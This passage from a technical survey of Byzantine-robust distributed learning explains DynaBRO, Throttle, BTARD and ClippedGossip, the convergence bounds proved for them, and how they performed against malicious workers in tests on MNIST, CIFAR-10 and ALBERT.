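Everything cancels except the last aggregate, for which each worker would have averaged about T gradients, so the attackers can cause only a tiny average bias. Each worker still computes only about log₂ T gradients per round on average, or about 13 for T = 10,000. The drawback is that g is noisier, but noise, unlike bias, largely cancels over many rounds.

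An attacker might take over a worker partway through a round, and at J = 10 the correction term would multiply the resulting error by 1,024. DynaBRO therefore applies the correction only if ĝ_J and ĝ_{J−1} are as close together as noise from honest workers would make them. Otherwise it uses ĝ₀ alone.

Let S be the number of rounds during which the set of attackers changes. For an (f, κ)-robust rule and workers with the same data, Dorfman and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors,

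average of E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ order of V√[LΔ(κ + 1/n)/T] + V²(κ + 1/n) · S/T

where V is a strict limit on the noise in any honest gradient. Up to about √T such rounds do not slow the rate. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to S, and if the attackers change during a fixed share of all rounds, a floor remains.

Changes between rounds do not count towards S. This is consistent with the lower bound because a DynaBRO round can contain hundreds of gradients per worker, and the attackers must stay the same while the workers compute them. If the attackers could switch after every gradient, every round would count towards S.

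Dorfman and colleagues tested DynaBRO on MNIST with 17 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, using the trimmed mean against reversed gradients. They drew a new set of attackers every K rounds, and DynaBRO's accuracy hardly depended on K. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 failed even at K = 100, but with β = 0.9 it still did well at K = 20.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each worker could turn Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. Momentum at β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when about a tenth of the workers were Byzantine on average. DynaBRO did much better than momentum in two harder settings, where the average was a third or more and the attackers sometimes had a majority. All methods used the same total number of gradients. The experiments left out the defence's check on the correction term and did not test centered clipping.

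### False identities

An attacker can also increase the Byzantine share by registering many false workers, which is called a Sybil attack. Karimireddy and colleagues propose registering workers in advance, which can prevent this but does not stop an attacker from taking over a registered machine later.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* proposes a rule for workers that join an open run midway. Each newcomer must prove that it has computed honest gradients over many consecutive rounds before its messages count. Each false identity therefore requires computing power, so an attacker's influence is limited by its hardware rather than by the number of accounts it can open. The rule is a heuristic, and an attacker with a lot of hardware can still gain a large share of the influence.

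### Messages that arrive one at a time

Waiting for all workers makes every round as slow as the slowest machine. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and sends the updated model back to that worker. The server then has no group of messages to take a median of, and a Byzantine worker can flood it with messages.

Otsuka and colleagues solve the first problem with one iteration of centered clipping, which can treat each message separately once the server has fixed the centre and the radius. Clipping alone does not stop flooding, since a worker that sends a hundred messages would have a hundred times the influence. The method of Otsuka and colleagues, Throttle, therefore gives a worker's first message in a round the weight 1/n and its later ones the weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, for some q above 1. The total weight of one worker cannot exceed

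1/n + 1/(q − 1)

The round ends when every worker has reported at least once. The server then resets the weights, discards unfinished computations and sends all workers the current model.

Otsuka and colleagues prove convergence up to a remaining error with two main parts. The first is the usual cδσ², which arises because the workers send raw gradients. The second is of order G²f²/(q − 1)², where G is the greatest length of an honest gradient and f is the number of Byzantine workers. With f = 5, reducing the second part to 0.01G² requires a q of about 51, which gives repeated messages very little weight. But in a test without attackers, convergence was fastest at a much lower q of 1.1, where one worker's repeated messages could together have ten times the weight of all the first messages.

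In flooding tests on MNIST, Byzantine workers sent up to 94% of all messages. Throttle stayed highly accurate under flooding that severely reduced the accuracy of several other asynchronous methods. But the algorithm as printed sets no time limit for a round, so a single Byzantine worker that never reports would keep the weights from being reset, and the other workers' messages would soon have almost no effect. A time limit would solve this, but it would also exclude honest workers that are slow.

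Worker momentum could remove the first part of the remaining error but not the second. Otsuka and colleagues also note that momentum is hard to combine with gradients that are out of date when they arrive.

### Sharing the server's work

Without a server, the workers must aggregate their messages themselves, and a Byzantine worker can send a false result as well as a false gradient. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* assumes that all workers can reach each other and that the training data are public. In its protocol, BTARD, each worker splits its gradient into n parts. Worker j collects part j from every worker, combines these parts with centered clipping and sends back the result.

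The worker repeats the clipping until the clipped offsets cancel, so the final centre is the result itself:

Σ clip(mᵢ − v) = 0

This equation lets the others check the result without collecting all the messages. After worker j commits to an answer, the group draws a random direction. Every worker then broadcasts one number, the component of its clipped offset in that direction. If the numbers do not add up to zero, somebody has cheated.

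BTARD counters small, steady attacks by having randomly chosen validators recompute other workers' gradients, instead of using worker momentum. The random seed for each mini-batch is public, so validators can reproduce an honest gradient exactly and detect even a tiny false shift. If a validator accuses a worker, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong. Byzantine workers can therefore attack in only a limited number of rounds before validators catch them. Reaching a squared gradient ten times smaller increases the attackers' part of the bound on the number of rounds tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for ordinary worker momentum.

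The first test trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, 7 of them Byzantine. With one validator per round, random checks should expose all seven attackers after about 37 rounds on average, and in the experiments exposing them usually took fewer than 150. With τ = 1, one validator was enough against every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. Without attackers, final accuracy was 0.6% lower than with plain averaging.

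In this test, stopping the clipping after a few iterations could noticeably reduce accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues had found one iteration sufficient, but their server started clipping from the previous aggregate and faced a smaller share of Byzantine workers.

The second test trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on text from Wikipedia with 7 of 16 machines malicious. The model recovered from the attacks, and it recovered faster with the smaller radius. The researchers left out *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange of gradients in every round. These are the two best-known time-coupled attacks, so we don't know how the protocol performs against them on a language model. The protocol also cannot protect training on private data, because validators could not recompute the gradients.

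### Clipping around one's own model

Workers in a sensor network may be able to reach only their neighbours. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, adapt centered clipping to this case. An earlier version of the paper called the method self-centered clipping. Each worker i keeps its own model xᵢ, improves it with a step of worker momentum and exchanges it with its neighbours. It then computes

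xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ))

where the weights Wᵢⱼ add up to 1. The worker clips around its own model, so the centre is always one that an honest worker computed. If a worker at 0 gives equal weight to itself and to three neighbours at 1, 1 and 100, a radius of 2 moves it to 1, while plain averaging would move it to 25.5.

The attackers' power depends on their position in the network as well as on their number. He and colleagues measure it by δ_max, the largest total weight that any honest worker gives to Byzantine neighbours. A second number, the spectral gap γ, describes how quickly plain averaging with neighbours brings the honest workers into agreement. It is 1 if all honest workers are connected to each other and 0 if the network falls apart without the attackers. Worker momentum with this rule brings the average squared gradient down to a floor of order

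δ_max ζ²/γ²

With identical data, the floor disappears. The proof requires δ_max to be at most of order γ², so a sparse network tolerates very few attackers.

No method can avoid this dependence entirely. Suppose that two equally large groups, A and B, have only one connection between them, and that a single Byzantine worker has one connection to each. Everyone in A holds the number 0. In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to represent a third group that holds 1. In the second case, everyone in B holds 1, and the attacker's invented group holds 0. Group A sees one group with 0 and one with 1 in both cases, so it can't tell them apart, however large the groups are, even though the true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

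He and colleagues tested a similar network without any attackers. One group of workers had the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. The geometric median and the trimmed mean reached only 50% accuracy, because workers treated the single message from the other group as an outlier. Clipping shortened that message but still used it, and did as well as plain averaging. Adding a second connection between the groups raised γ from 0.015 to 0.029 and lowered the factor 1/γ² from about 4,200 to 1,200. In two better-connected networks with 9 or 10 honest workers and 2 attackers, clipping gave the best results under all the attacks tested, followed by the geometric median.

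Choosing the clipping radius is again the difficult part. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that the threshold is central to such algorithms, much as the step size is to gradient descent. In ClippedGossip's theory, the radius depends on quantities that workers cannot know, so He and colleagues used an adaptive rule based on the distances to a worker's closest neighbours. The rule worked well in their experiments but gives a slightly smaller radius than the proof requires.

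Newer methods are meant to close this gap. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes a rule that discards the most distant neighbours, then clips the rest at a threshold that workers can compute. Such rules still need a well-connected network so that the honest workers remain connected to each other. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) presents GT-PD, in which workers also clip around their own values. The clipping radius follows from known properties of the problem and, under a stated condition, is large enough to leave all honest messages unchanged. GT-PD also switches off connections at random, which limits how often a Byzantine neighbour can influence a worker.
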